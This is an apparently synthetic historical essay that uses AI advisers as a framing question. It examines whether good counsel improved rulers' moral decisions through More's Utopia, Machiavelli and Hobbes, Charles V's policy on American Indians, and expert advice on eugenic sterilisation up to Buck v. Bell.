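# Whether better advisers have improved rulers' moral and long-run decisions

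## What counts as good advice to a ruler, and how to tell whether it helped

Rulers have usually had help with moral questions. Kings kept confessors and court theologians, and modern governments appoint scientists and commissions and read the work of think tanks. AI advisers, meaning AI systems that counsel a person who still makes the decision, may soon be better at this than every human expert. The record of rulers who had good human advice is the nearest evidence on whether such advisers would help powerful people make better moral choices. That evidence is imperfect, because an AI system might exceed a ruler's ability by more than any human adviser ever has.

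The relevant decisions are value-laden, meaning they depend partly on facts and partly on what is right or worth having. A general can estimate how many ships an invasion needs, but a better estimate does not settle whether to invade.

### Means and ends

Advisers give advice about means when they tell a ruler how to reach a goal the ruler already has, and advice about ends when they tell the ruler that the goal itself is mistaken or deserves a different weight. Book I of Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) has an example of each. A speaker in the dialogue imagines the king of France in council, where his ministers advise him on the means to keep Milan, recover Naples and subdue Venice. One wants a league with the Venetians, to last only as long as it is useful. Another wants to hire German soldiers, and a third would win over the Emperor with money. The speaker then imagines giving advice about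 ends, telling the king to leave Italy alone and stay at home because France is already more than one man can govern well.

The line between advice about means and advice about ends is less clear than the example suggests. To support his case, the speaker tells of the Achorians, an invented people whose king conquered a second kingdom. The conquest brought rebellion, heavy taxes and endless war, until his subjects made him choose one of the two kingdoms. This story appeals to the king's own interest, and a minister could present the whole speech as advice on how to be a secure and well-loved king. Almost any end can be presented as a means to some larger end. A workable rule is to take the goal as the ruler put it to the advisers. The French king asked how to hold Milan, so an adviser who answers that he should not hold it is disputing the end, whatever reasons he gives.

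Writers have long disagreed about whether an adviser should challenge a ruler's goals. In the Seventh Letter (if he wrote it), Plato compares the adviser to a physician whose patient lives unhealthily. The physician must first change the patient's way of life, and should stop advising a patient who refuses to change it. Thomas Hobbes took a narrower view in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that counsel argues from the benefit of the person who receives it, and that a good counsellor's ends must not conflict with the ruler's. He considered speech that leads a ruler "towards other ends than his own" contrary to the counsellor's office. Hobbes was writing about passionate rhetoric there, so his view probably allows an adviser to show a king calmly that a goal will hurt the king himself. It leaves much less room for objecting that the goal will hurt someone else, as a great deal of moral advice does.

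Most rulers seem to have sided with Hobbes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will come to agree about what is good, observes that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview, then ask them how to carry it out, not whether their values are wrong. The essay offers this as an analogy for how people may use superintelligent AI and gives no figures. But if the observation is roughly right, cleverer advisers will mostly help rulers achieve the aims they already have. That is not always good, since better ministers would have helped the French king hold Milan for longer.

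### The quarrel over counsel

Raphael Hythloday, who imagines the French council, is a fictional Portuguese traveller and philosopher. His companions ask why such a learned man does not serve a king. One of them is a character called More, whom scholars call Morus to distinguish him from the author. Hythloday answers that it would do no good, because princes care more about war than the arts of peace. He says their ministers cannot bear to hear a better idea than their own, and when every other objection fails, they say that the old ways were good enough for their ancestors.

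Hythloday then recalls a conversation years earlier at the table of Cardinal John Morton, Lord Chancellor of England. A lawyer praised the hanging of thieves, sometimes twenty on one gibbet, and wondered why there were still so many thieves. Hythloday replied that the punishment was unjust and useless, since hungry men would steal whatever the penalty, and proposed forced labour instead. The lawyer said this would endanger the nation. Everyone agreed with him until the Cardinal remarked that the idea might be worth trying, and then they all praised it. Hythloday concludes that courtiers follow the great man's opinion rather than the argument.

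Morus agrees that the French king would ignore a sermon on staying at home, and he thinks it foolish to give advice that is certain to fail. He recommends a "more pliable" philosophy, which works within the play already on the stage. He argues that a sailor does not abandon ship because he cannot command the winds, and that a counsellor who cannot make things go well can still help them go "as little ill as possible." Hythloday does not believe that courts allow this. He says that they do not tolerate even silence, and that a man who approves of a wicked plan too coolly will be taken for a spy. He expects such a counsellor to end up endorsing the worst decisions and sharing the blame for them.

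Two disagreements about fact underlie the debate between Morus and Hythloday. Morus thinks that courts leave room for small improvements and that an adviser can make them without lending respectability to something worse, while Hythloday denies both claims.

More's own career supplies some evidence for both Morus and Hythloday. He joined Henry VIII's council by March 1518 and became Lord Chancellor in 1529. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas More*, he played a significant part in the diplomacy of the 1520s, took special satisfaction in the peace of Cambrai, and pressed the judges to temper the common law with equity. This record supports Morus's case. The dispute over the king's marriage is a strong illustration of Hythloday's. More could not in conscience support the annulment Henry wanted, but his office still obliged him to report to Parliament the opinions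 of European universities on it, most of which favoured the king. He resigned in May 1532, refused an oath that repudiated the pope's authority, and was executed in July 1535.

In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written a few years before *Utopia*, Niccolò Machiavelli blames the failure of good advice on the prince, whereas Hythloday blames the court. Machiavelli calls it an "infallible rule" that nobody can advise a prince well unless the prince is already wise. He argues that counsellors pursue their own interests unless necessity keeps them honest. If an unwise prince consults several, they will disagree, and he will be unable to reconcile them or see through them. If he relies entirely on one very prudent man, he may be governed well for a while, but that man will soon take the state from him. Machiavelli concludes that good counsel comes from the prince's prudence and does not create it.

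In chapter 22, Machiavelli softens this a good deal. He sorts minds into those that understand things unaided, those that understand when someone else explains, and those that understand neither way. A prince of the second sort has no original ideas, but he can tell a minister's good work from bad. So a ruler can benefit from advice if he has judgment, even if he lacks wisdom.

If Machiavelli is right, better advisers help only rulers who can already recognise good advice, and are wasted on the rest or dangerous to them. This claim is hard to test because Machiavelli also holds that an observer should judge a prince's intelligence by the men around him. If every prince is judged wise or foolish according to his advisers, no case could count against the claim. A fair test needs evidence of the ruler's judgment that is independent of the advisers' quality. Useful cases might include a ruler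 who decided badly with one set of advisers and well with another, or a mediocre ruler whom a good council reliably kept from bad decisions.

### Five tests

The dispute mixes together several problems that can occur separately. A king may never ask for advice, may ask and hear only flattery, or may hear the truth and ignore it. Five questions help distinguish these problems, and they apply equally well to a modern cabinet and a Renaissance court.

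1. Did the ruler seek the advice? It counts as sought if the ruler asked for it, or set up a body to give it, before deciding. Machiavelli thought a prince should ask about everything and discourage advice that he had not asked for.
2. Did the advisers speak candidly? They did if they told the ruler what they believed, including the unwelcome part. Private letters and minutes are usually better evidence of this than published reports.
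3. Did the ruler heed the advice? The ruler must have changed or made a decision because of it, and not merely have agreed with it already.
4. Did the government carry the decision through? It must have enforced the decision, and the decision must have survived later opposition.
5. Was the outcome better than it would have been without the advice?

The third test is the easiest to get wrong because rulers sometimes call in advisers to justify a decision they have already made, a practice that may be called legitimating use. The policy then matches the advice, even though the advice did not change it. Hythloday describes a version in which a minister urges the king to have the judges argue the crown's cases in front of him. The minister reasons that one judge will always find a pretext in the king's favour, and that once the judges disagree, the king can interpret the law as he likes.

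Cardinal Morton's dinner shows that advice can pass some tests and fail others. Morton sought advice when he cut the lawyer short and asked Hythloday what punishment would be better. Hythloday answered candidly. Morton half heeded him by proposing a trial of his plan, but the guests praised it only to please their host. Then a jester and a friar began to quarrel, Morton rose from the table, and nothing more came of the plan. Morton, the most powerful man in the room, seems to have listened well but nobody followed up, although Hythloday counts the evening as proof that nobody listens.

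### Why the record misleads

The fifth test matters most, but hindsight biases it. People tend to call past advice good when it matches what they now believe. Forethought points out that this is circular, because modern people are products of the same history that produced modern values and so naturally prefer those values to older ones. Had Germany won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, prevailing values might be much more authoritarian, and historians would presumably honour different advisers. An adviser's agreement with present values is therefore weak evidence that the advice was sound when the ruler heard it, though none of this shows that the abolition of slavery, say, was not an improvement.

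The historian Barbara Tuchman tried to guard against hindsight in *The March of Folly* (1984), a study of governments that acted against their own interests. According to Time's *The March of Folly by Barbara W. Tuchman*, she required that people at the time saw the policy as folly and that a sensible alternative was available. These are good rules, but a reviewer at the University of Sydney, in *The March of Folly (1984) by Barbara Tuchman*, still called the book "a glib festival of hindsight." A historian who knows that a policy failed can nearly always find someone who warned against it. It takes more effort to count the people who gave equally confident warnings and were wrong.

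A second distortion is that refused advice is easier to trace, through resignations, trials and memoirs, than accepted advice, which often leaves a statute with no adviser's name on it. In *The Utopia within Utopia (1516)*, Mishael Knight (2025) compared the statute book with the reforms that Hythloday urges at Morton's table in *Utopia* (restoring ruined farms and villages, reviving the cloth trade, curbing idle retainers). Knight found that England had enacted a counterpart to almost all of them while Morton was chancellor, although readers have usually taken them for new ideas. An act of 1489–90, for instance, ordered landowners to maintain or restore farmhouses that enclosure threatened. The only new proposal was to stop hanging thieves, and it was the one Morton asked about. This famous complaint that rulers ignore advice therefore centres on a minister who had already done most of what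 his critic wanted, though the statutes do not record who advised him to do it.

The procedures these writers recommended would widen the gap. Machiavelli wanted the prince to hear his counsellors and then deliberate alone, and Hobbes thought it better to hear each counsellor separately than in an assembly. A court that followed these procedures would leave little evidence of which argument had persuaded the ruler.

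There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Plato advised the wise man to speak up against bad policy unless he would be ignored or killed for it, and Morus likewise would not offer advice that had no chance of being accepted. Advisers who reason like this withhold their most unwelcome opinions, so rulers have less advice to reject and appear more receptive than they were. It is not obvious which bias is larger, and the answer probably differs from court to court.

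The last difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the advice. Morton said the scheme was hard to judge because no one had tried it, so he proposed that the king reprieve some condemned thieves and put them to labour. If the method worked, the king could adopt it, and if it failed, he could still hang them. The experiment was crude, with no comparison group, but it would have taught England something at little risk to anyone except the thieves, who already faced hanging. Few large decisions can be tested even this well. A king who invades Italy cannot see what would have happened if he had stayed at home. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as what the ruler intended before the advisers spoke, what similar governments did without such advice, and whether the recommended course was feasible at the time. Such evidence can make it likely that advice changed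 a decision, but it is much weaker for judging whether the change was for the better.

### Judging by two standards

The remedy for hindsight is to judge each decision twice, first by the values the ruler professed and then by later moral opinion. The first standard measures only whether the advice helped rulers do what they themselves called right, so it does not depend on the present being wiser than the past. The second is necessary because some rulers professed terrible values, and advice that helped them act on those values was not good advice.

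Hythloday's alternative to hanging shows how the verdicts can differ. He took it from the Polylerites, another invented people, who made thieves repay their victims and labour on public works. The lawyer and the Cardinal both accepted fewer thieves and a safer realm as the standard, and by that standard Hythloday had a good argument for the plan. If theft and murder carry the same penalty, he said, a robber has every reason to kill the witness. Later readers would also prefer the plan to hanging, but they would hardly approve of it, because the Polylerites called these convicts slaves, cropped a piece from one ear of each, and put to death any who accepted money or touched a weapon.

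More's conduct in office shows a sharper difference between the two standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts six executions for heresy during his chancellorship, three of them with his personal involvement. The law required judges to root out heresy, and the king had published a defence of Catholic orthodoxy in 1521, so More was doing his duty by the realm's declared values. Most people today would call what he did persecution. An account of what his service achieved should include both judgments.

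Rulers profess values that suit them, so those values must be used with care when judging advice. In More's dialogue, one minister proposes that the king raise money for a war he does not mean to fight, then make peace with a show of piety and concern for his subjects' lives. A professed value is better evidence when the ruler has given up money, territory or popularity for it. The fair comparison is with what the ruler professed before the adviser arrived, especially when the advice is about ends, because such advice aims to change the ruler's values. A king whom an adviser has talked into conquest will naturally say afterwards that conquest was right.

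## Charles V and the rights of American Indians, 1511–1573

The Spanish Crown had put its values in writing before any adviser challenged its conduct in America. Pope Alexander VI granted it the new lands in 1493 so that it would convert their peoples, and Queen Isabella regarded them as her free vassals. Yet in 1503 she let colonists make them work, usually under the encomienda. This gave a colonist, the encomendero, the labour and tribute of a group of Indians whom he was supposed to protect and teach Christianity. Over the next seventy years friars, professors and judges told the Crown that its subjects were breaking the commitments it had made. Charles V, who ruled Spain from 1516 to 1556, often asked for such advice and made much of it law.

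### A sermon and the first laws

In 1511 Antonio de Montesinos, a Dominican friar on Hispaniola, told the encomenderos in a sermon that they were sinning against the Indians. He threatened to refuse them confession and absolution. The account comes from Bartolomé de las Casas, who held Indians himself at the time and later became a Dominican and the Indians' best-known defender.

King Ferdinand called a council at Burgos, and the Laws of Burgos followed in 1512–13. They required encomenderos to feed and instruct their Indians, limited work in the gold mines to five months at a stretch, and kept women out of the mines after the fourth month of pregnancy. But they left the encomienda in place. *New Spain*, History on Trial's timeline of the conquest, records that they also forced Indians to move to new settlements and permitted coercion where the Crown thought it necessary. Montesinos had given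 advice about ends when he asked by what right Spaniards held Indians in servitude, but the council replied with advice about means, on how to hold them more decently.

One of the royal jurists, Juan López de Palacios Rubios, then drafted the Requerimiento, a summons to submit to the Church and the Crown or face war. Before attacking, soldiers read it aloud in Spanish to people who could not understand it. The practice, which lasted until 1556, is a clear example of rulers using an adviser's work to legitimate conquest.

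Charles inherited the problem and changed his mind about it several times. García Añoveros (2000), in *Carlos V y la abolición de la esclavitud de los indios*, traces these changes through Charles's orders. In 1526 Charles forbade captains to make war on Indians unless two priests travelling with them agreed in writing. In August 1530 he banned the enslavement of Indians, even in a just war. In February 1534 he allowed it again for men captured in just wars, after "many and principal persons" had written from the colonies. They told him that estates were failing for lack of slaves, and that more Indians were dying because soldiers could no longer enslave them. García Añoveros notes that the reasons given in 1530 were moral and legal, while those given in 1534 were mostly economic and political. Charles had thus followed moral advice in 1530, then abandoned it within four years on the advice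 of men who knew the colonies better than most theologians did.

### Vitoria's lectures

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican, held the leading chair of theology at Salamanca. In his 1539 lectures on the Indians, he rejected most of the grounds on which Spain claimed to rule America. He argued that the pope had no worldly power over unbelievers, so his grant could put the kings in charge of preaching but could not give them title to the land. Unbelievers kept the right to their property. Aristotle's remark that barbarians are natural slaves meant that the wise should guide the ignorant, not that anyone had a right to own them. If Indians sinned against natural law, the right to punish them belonged to their own rulers.

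Vitoria then offered some grounds he thought could be valid. Spaniards could travel and trade in the Indies if they did no harm, and Indian princes had no right to stop them. If persuasion failed and the Indians attacked, Spaniards could defend themselves and, against persistent malice, take captives. They could also protect preachers and converts, and rescue innocent people from sacrifice. He added that the Indians had good reason to fear armed strangers, so their resistance might be an honest mistake. In that case the war would be just on both sides, and the Spaniards would have to show restraint.

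A king could use these lectures to condemn the conquest or to defend it. But in November 1539 Charles wrote to the prior of Vitoria's convent, ordering him to stop the friars from debating the Crown's rights in the Indies and to collect what they had written. Yet in 1541 he was consulting Vitoria on how much teaching Indians needed before baptism. He seems to have been much more comfortable with Vitoria's advice on how Spain should act in the Indies than with his views on whether it should be there.

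### The junta of 1542 and the New Laws

Las Casas returned to Spain in 1540 to recruit missionaries and lobby for reform. In the spring and summer of 1542 Charles assembled a special committee, or junta, at Valladolid. Las Casas read it a long account of Spanish atrocities and a list of remedies, including abolishing the encomienda. Charles signed the New Laws at Barcelona on 20 November. According to their preamble, printed in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, prelates, knights, clergy and councillors had debated the matter several times in his presence.

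The New Laws forbade enslaving Indians for any cause, including rebellion. Courts had to free existing slaves whose owners could not show lawful title, and pay advocates to pursue the cases. Officials, bishops and monasteries lost their encomiendas at once, and so did the principal offenders in Peru's recent civil war. The clause that caused most of the trouble barred new encomiendas and ended the inheritance of existing ones, so a holder's Indians would pass to the Crown when he died. Another clause ordered pearl fishing in Venezuela, where many divers had died, to stop if the deaths could not be prevented, because Charles valued the divers' lives above his profit.

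Historians have long disagreed about how much of this was due to Las Casas. *The New Laws* (2012), a chapter in a biography of him, says he was more closely associated with the laws than anyone else and treats them as the practical result of new theories of human freedom. Other historians think Las Casas gave Charles a pretext for breaking the colonists' power.

Masters (2022), in *¿Por qué se decretaron las Leyes Nuevas de 1542?*, found a third explanation in the archives. Two factions of conquerors, led by Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro, were fighting over Peru and trying to buy influence on the Council of the Indies, which governed the colonies from Spain. In 1535 Almagro set aside 40,000 ducats to bribe its leading members, and his agent later arranged for his son to marry a councillor's daughter. Pizarro gave rich encomiendas to another councillor's sons. By early 1541 lawsuits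 between the factions had exposed the private interests of four of the Council's five ministers. Then Mencía de Esquivel, the wife of a judge brought in from another council, reported that Hernando Pizarro's agent had offered her a thousand gold doubloons. The emperor was told about the offer in a secret memorandum of March 1541 and urged to investigate in an undated one.

Las Casas made his first known complaint of corruption in the Council on 4 April 1542, more than a year after that memorandum. Masters concludes that the scandal in Peru opened the way for reform and that Las Casas's influence came mainly through the junta. Masters acknowledges that no document proves the two memoranda prompted the inspection of the Council, and the inspection's findings are lost. But the chronology counts heavily against the older story, in which everything followed from Las Casas exposing the Council.

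The advice was still important. A bribery scandal is a good reason to dismiss councillors and to give the Council its first written rules of conduct, as the New Laws did, but it is a weak reason to free slaves. According to surviving minutes of the junta, Las Casas and several allies pressed for the clauses on the encomienda, and Masters accepts that they got them. Two of the ministers compromised by the scandal sat in the junta, so the scandal does not seem to have helped by silencing the colonists' friends.

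The Crown's own interest is harder to separate from the advice. Encomenderos wanted to hold their Indians for ever and to judge them as lords, and a king had good reason to prevent that whatever friars advised. He would also receive the tribute from each encomienda that lapsed. The clause on inheritance is therefore weak evidence that moral advice moved Charles. The ban on slavery is better evidence, although the Crown stood to gain from it too, since free vassals paid tribute. Charles had already tried a ban in 1530 because of reports of abuses, before there was any scandal in Peru. The pearl clause is perhaps the best evidence, because it put his own revenue at risk. Most likely, the scandal explains the timing, the advisers supplied much of the content, and the Crown's interest made the attack on the encomienda easier to accept.

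### The revolt and the retreat

The first viceroy of Peru, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 with orders to enforce the New Laws. The encomenderos revolted under Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother. According to *Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela, encomenderos and expenses for the pacification of Peru*, the viceroy spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army that never saw action, because his own side betrayed him and put him on a ship for Spain. He escaped and raised another force, but the rebels defeated and killed him at Iñaquito, near Quito, on 18 January 1546. Salinero (2015), in *Rebeliones coloniales y gobierno de las Indias*, estimates that the revolt mobilised at least 1,500 Spaniards, in a colony that had only 3,000 to 4,000 at the start of the 1550s.

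Charles revoked the ban on inheritance at Mechelen on 20 October 1545, three months before the viceroy died at Iñaquito. Short accounts often give the impression that the viceroy's death forced him to back down. *New Laws of 1542*, an encyclopedia entry by Burkholder, mentions the rebellion and the death first and then describes the Crown as relenting in the face of the violence. Charles was giving way to a revolt in which he might lose Peru, and also to petitions from Mexico. Some of the petitions came from Franciscans and from Dominicans, who belonged to Las Casas's own order. These friars advised the king to back down, warning that Spaniards would abandon the country if they could not leave their Indians to their children.

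The concession let an encomendero pass his grant to one heir, for a second "life". It did not end the revolt, which lasted until Pedro de la Gasca, the king's new envoy, captured Pizarro in April 1548. Salinero points out that most of the rebels held no encomienda and hoped to win one by fighting. More revolts followed in the 1550s.

Antonio de Mendoza, the viceroy of New Spain (roughly modern Mexico), declined to enforce the contested clauses, and his colony stayed quiet. Burkholder calls him the wiser man. That is fair as a judgment on statecraft, but the comparison with Peru doesn't isolate the effect of a viceroy's tact. Peru had just come out of a civil war, and the New Laws singled out its leading men for punishment, so even a tactful viceroy would have faced armed men with much to lose. Mendoza also kept the peace by not enforcing much of the law.

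Events in Guatemala suggest that firm enforcement was possible elsewhere. Alonso Maldonado, the first president of its royal court, did almost nothing to enforce the New Laws. In October 1545 Las Casas, by then bishop of Chiapas, went before the court to demand that it act. Maldonado called him a bad man, a bad friar and a bad bishop, and threatened to send him home in irons. Las Casas and the bishop of Nicaragua reported that Maldonado and his circle were living off more than 60,000 Indians.

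Alonso López Cerrato replaced him in 1548 and freed slaves without giving their owners a hearing. Francisco de Bustamante, a senior Franciscan, complained in 1551 that Cerrato had done it with hammer blows, whereas Mendoza had used a silent file. Guatemala did not rebel. In neighbouring Nicaragua, however, a royal judge had banished a governor for abuses, and in 1550 the governor's sons murdered the bishop. Cerrato was also lucky to arrive just after la Gasca had shown what happened to rebels. The same law had quite different results depending on who enforced it and how strong the colonists were.

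### The debate at Valladolid

Las Casas left his diocese for good in 1546 and sailed for Spain the next year. He tried to obtain through confession what the courts would not give him, writing rules that let confessors absolve an encomendero or slave owner only after he had signed a deed before a notary to restore what he had taken. In one rule he called the conquests unjust and tyrannical. His enemies accused him of treason and heresy, saying that this denied the king's title to America. Las Casas answered with a treatise that based Spanish rule on the pope's grant. He probably believed it, but the episode shows how close a candid adviser could come to saying what the Crown would not hear.

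His main opponent was Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who had served as Charles's chronicler. Sepúlveda's dialogue defending the wars had circulated in manuscript, but the universities of Salamanca and Alcalá advised against printing it. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, Charles halted conquests in the Americas in April 1550, and on 15 August the two men began arguing their cases before a panel in Valladolid.

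The panel had fourteen judges, including theologians and members of the royal councils. The official question was how Spaniards should preach the faith in the New World, and how its peoples could become subject to the emperor without injury to his conscience. Domingo de Soto, a theologian on the panel who summarised the speeches for his colleagues, recorded that the two men had argued about the narrower question of whether the king could lawfully make war on the Indians before preaching to them, so that they would be easier to convert once conquered. Both men took conversion as the goal, so the dispute was formally about means, but it still depended on whether a Christian king had any duty to respect the Indians' own governments and property.

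Sepúlveda spoke first, for three hours according to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history. He gave four reasons for war.

1. The Indians practised idolatry and human sacrifice, which were grave sins against natural law. God had used the Israelites to punish the Canaanites for such sins, and Christian princes could do likewise.
2. The Indians were barbarians by nature, and barbarians ought to obey more civilised people. If they refused, it was lawful to compel them.
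3. Conquest would make preaching faster and safer.
4. War would rescue the victims of sacrifice and cannibalism.

Las Casas's reply took several days. On the first point, he said that punishment requires jurisdiction, and that neither pope nor king had any over people who had never belonged to the Church. He said the Israelites' wars were no model for anyone else, because the Israelites had been recovering land that God had promised them.

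He answered the second by distinguishing four kinds of barbarian. Only people who lived like wild beasts were barbarians in the strict sense, and the Indians had both law and government. He wrote an enormous book to prove it, comparing them favourably with the ancient peoples of Europe. García Añoveros points out that later writers often misstate Sepúlveda's position. Sepúlveda said in a letter that he did not want barbarians enslaved, only brought under Spanish rule for their own benefit, with their property left to them. It is unclear how conquerors who fought for plunder would have ruled people without enslaving them or taking their property.

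Las Casas answered the third argument by saying that belief has to be free, so a war would produce false converts and make everyone else hate Christianity.

The fourth argument was the hardest for Las Casas. Vitoria and several other theologians accepted in principle that a prince could fight to save innocent people. Las Casas answered that such a war would kill more innocents than it saved, and that the Indians had an excusable reason for human sacrifice, a custom their whole society approved. The argument about lives saved depended on the number of victims, but neither man could prove his figure. Sepúlveda wrote that Mexicans had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, and Las Casas denied that it had been even fifty.

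Las Casas later published the record without a licence. It appears in English as *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, and it includes Soto's summary, twelve objections by Sepúlveda and a long reply to each, but no decision. The judges met again in the spring of 1551 and then dispersed. No joint verdict survives, and Las Casas and Sepúlveda both claimed to have won. The panel was not neutral, because two of the judges, Soto and Melchor Cano, belonged to the school of theologians that rejected most of Sepúlveda's grounds for war. Charles may have wanted their answer, or he may have found few eminent theologians who held the opposite view.

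If Charles meant the halt to conquests, it was a real sacrifice for a king short of money, but in practice conquest largely continued. In Chile, Pedro de Valdivia kept conquering Mapuche territory, founding Concepción in 1550 and more towns afterward, until the Mapuche killed him in 1553. By 1556 the Crown was issuing instructions for new expeditions, on condition that they went in peace.

### What survived

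Philip II, Charles's son, gave the policy its lasting form in the ordinances of July 1573. He forbade anyone to call an expedition a "conquest" and approved the word "pacification" instead. Settlers were to win Indians over by trade, kindness and preaching. If the Indians still resisted, settlers could use force but were to do as little harm as possible. The ordinances made Las Casas's method the rule and kept an exception of the kind Vitoria had allowed.

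The ban on slavery survived best. García Añoveros believes that it freed all the Indian slaves, because owners had to produce titles and hardly any had them. But his evidence is mainly the Crown's own orders, and Charles told officials to free slaves in 1545, 1548, 1549, 1550, 1551 and 1553, which suggests that people were not obeying. Pedro Ramírez, a judge in Guatemala, wrote in 1556 that more than 5,000 slaves had gone free in his district, taking credit for what was mostly Cerrato's work. In 1559 Ramírez himself led an expedition against the Lacandon Maya, with royal permission, and brought back about 150 of them as slaves of war. In 1608 Philip III allowed Spaniards to enslave Mapuche rebels in Chile.

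Indians who were never enslaved gained something from official limits on tribute. In Chiapas the judge Juan Rogel cut the tribute of one town by more than 1,500 gold castellanos, and of two others by about 1,000 each. He also ended much of the unpaid work in sugar mills and mines. The encomienda lasted into the eighteenth century, but its holders never won a general right to keep their Indians permanently.

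Epidemics killed far more people than any law could have saved, and compulsory labour continued in other forms. In 1573, the year of the new ordinances, the viceroy Francisco de Toledo began drafting more than 13,000 Indian men a year for the silver mines of Potosí.

The advice made the Crown's laws better and its practice somewhat better by the values the Crown professed, with large differences between provinces. The improvement is still real by later moral opinion, but it came within a conquest that the Crown never seriously considered giving up. On the five tests, the Crown sought the advice, much of it was candid, and Charles heeded a good part of it, but the most common failure was in carrying it out.

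### Las Casas and African slavery

One piece of Las Casas's advice met little resistance. In a 1516 memorandum on how to save the Indians of the Caribbean, he proposed bringing in African slaves to do the heavy work in the mines. Two years later Charles licensed a courtier to ship 4,000 Africans to the islands. Ships had been carrying African slaves to Hispaniola since the beginning of the century, and colonists and other friars were asking for more. Las Casas did not cause the trade, but his proposal gave a humane reason for something the colonists already wanted.

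Las Casas seems to have assumed that the Africans were lawful captives from just wars. Colonists gave the same excuse for enslaving Indians, and he spent decades arguing against it on the Indians' behalf. By about 1546 he had learned how Portuguese traders got their captives. He then condemned the trade, compared it with the enslavement of the Indians, and judged that his own carelessness had made him guilty. He put this confession in his *History of the Indies*, which first appeared in print in 1875.

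The New Laws also left Africans enslaved. In the clause on pearls, Charles ordered the bishop and the judge in Venezuela to protect the lives of both African and Indian divers, but he freed only Indians. Las Casas could have recognized the wrong with the moral theory he already held, but he needed to ask how the Africans had been captured. The colonists who disputed his other claims had no reason to raise that question.

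## Expert support for eugenic sterilisation, 1907–1976

Charles V's theologians mostly sided with the people his colonists were mistreating. Four centuries later, many scientists and doctors advised governments to surgically sterilise people with disabilities or mental illnesses, who had done nothing wrong. These advisers were eugenists, who hoped to improve a population by influencing who had children. The United States, Germany and Sweden turned the advice into law. Britain, where the movement began, received much the same advice but never made it law.

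### What the advisers claimed

The advice combined a claim about heredity with a claim about what the state may do. The first was that "feeble-mindedness" (a loose term for intellectual disability), insanity and perhaps crime ran in families. Almost all geneticists of the time blamed feeble-mindedness on a single recessive gene, which affects only children who inherit a copy from each parent. The second was that the state may stop people from having children for the good of everyone else. An unsigned article, *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), sets out both claims. The writer reported that a large body of medical opinion held these conditions to be hereditary, quoted the maxim that the people's welfare is the highest law, and warned that sterilisation would take away a right as old as the human race. No discovery about heredity could show that the state should take away that right,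 so a doctor who recommended sterilisation was giving moral advice with a scientist's authority.

The factual claim had problems too. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, himself a eugenist, worked out how fast sterilisation could work if the single-gene theory were true. If a share *q* of all copies of the gene are defective and people choose partners at random, a child gets two defective copies with probability *q*², so an incidence of 1 in 100 means that *q* is 0.1. Nine-tenths of the defective copies are then in healthy carriers, whom sterilisation doesn't reach. If no affected person has children, *q* falls to *q*/(1 + *q*) in one generation and to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. Reducing the incidence from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 22 generations. The next tenfold reduction takes 68 more, and the one after that 216. Punnett concluded that real progress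 would need about 8,000 years.

The statistician Ronald Fisher replied in 1924 with the same arithmetic. One generation of sterilisation lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.091 and the incidence by 17.4 per cent, and three generations lower the incidence by more than 40 per cent. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the Eugenics Society, the movement's British lobby, built a campaign on the 17.4 per cent figure. The Society's president, Sir Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. But the 17.4 per cent figure depends heavily on the condition being common. For a condition affecting 1 person in 10,000, the formula gives a fall of only 2 per cent.

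Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who had worked for years with affected families, called Fisher's figure an "absurdity". Punnett's assumptions imply that about one affected child in five has an affected parent, but Tredgold put the true share at about one in twenty. The Society dropped the figure within months. Fisher did not believe the simple theory behind the figure. According to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, he wrote that no responsible authority would claim that all cases were genetically alike. He still thought sterilisation would work faster than Punnett had calculated, because affected people often had children with each other.

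### The United States

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, for "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists" in state institutions. *Expertise and the "new science" of eugenics* counts 26 states with such laws by 1927. Most of these states rarely used their laws. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, studied why and blamed bad drafting. State courts had struck down many of the laws, and officials found others too confusing to apply. In *Eugenical Sterilization in the United States* (1922), Laughlin offered legislators a model law that he thought would survive in court.

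Harry Laughlin's model law was advice to legislators on how to pursue a goal they had already accepted. Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"* reproduces the text, which gave each state a "State Eugenicist" with power to investigate anyone, make arrests and ask a court to order sterilisation. Laughlin aimed it at parents of the "socially inadequate". This class included the feeble-minded, the insane, the blind, the deaf, orphans, tramps and paupers, whatever the cause of their condition, and he did not explain how being an orphan could be inherited. The court still had to find that a person would pass on some inferior quality, but it was enough if a quarter of the person's possible children would probably be socially inadequate.

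Virginia based its 1924 statute on the model. Officials at the state's colony for "epileptics and feeble-minded" then chose a patient, Carrie Buck, for a test case. Her foster parents had sent her there at 17, shortly after she had a baby. The Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *Carrie Buck's Story* reports that a relative of the foster parents had raped her, which nobody raised at the trial. Laughlin placed her family among the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless" whites of the South, according to DocsTeach's *Deposition of Harry H. Laughlin*. Arthur Estabrook, a eugenics field worker, testified about her mother and her baby. Buck's lawyer called no witnesses and failed to exploit serious weaknesses in the experts' testimony, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell*.

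Laughlin's drafting had shaped the law, but his evidence against Buck served to legitimate the colony's existing decision to sterilise her. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1927 by eight votes to one. In the opinion, which Encyclopedia Virginia reprints, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes took the lower court's findings about heredity as given and supplied the moral premise himself. He reasoned that because the nation could ask its best citizens to die for it, it could ask "lesser sacrifices" of people who already sapped its strength. He concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The third generation was Buck's daughter Vivian, who later made her school's honour roll. Pierce Butler, a devout Catholic, dissented without writing an opinion.

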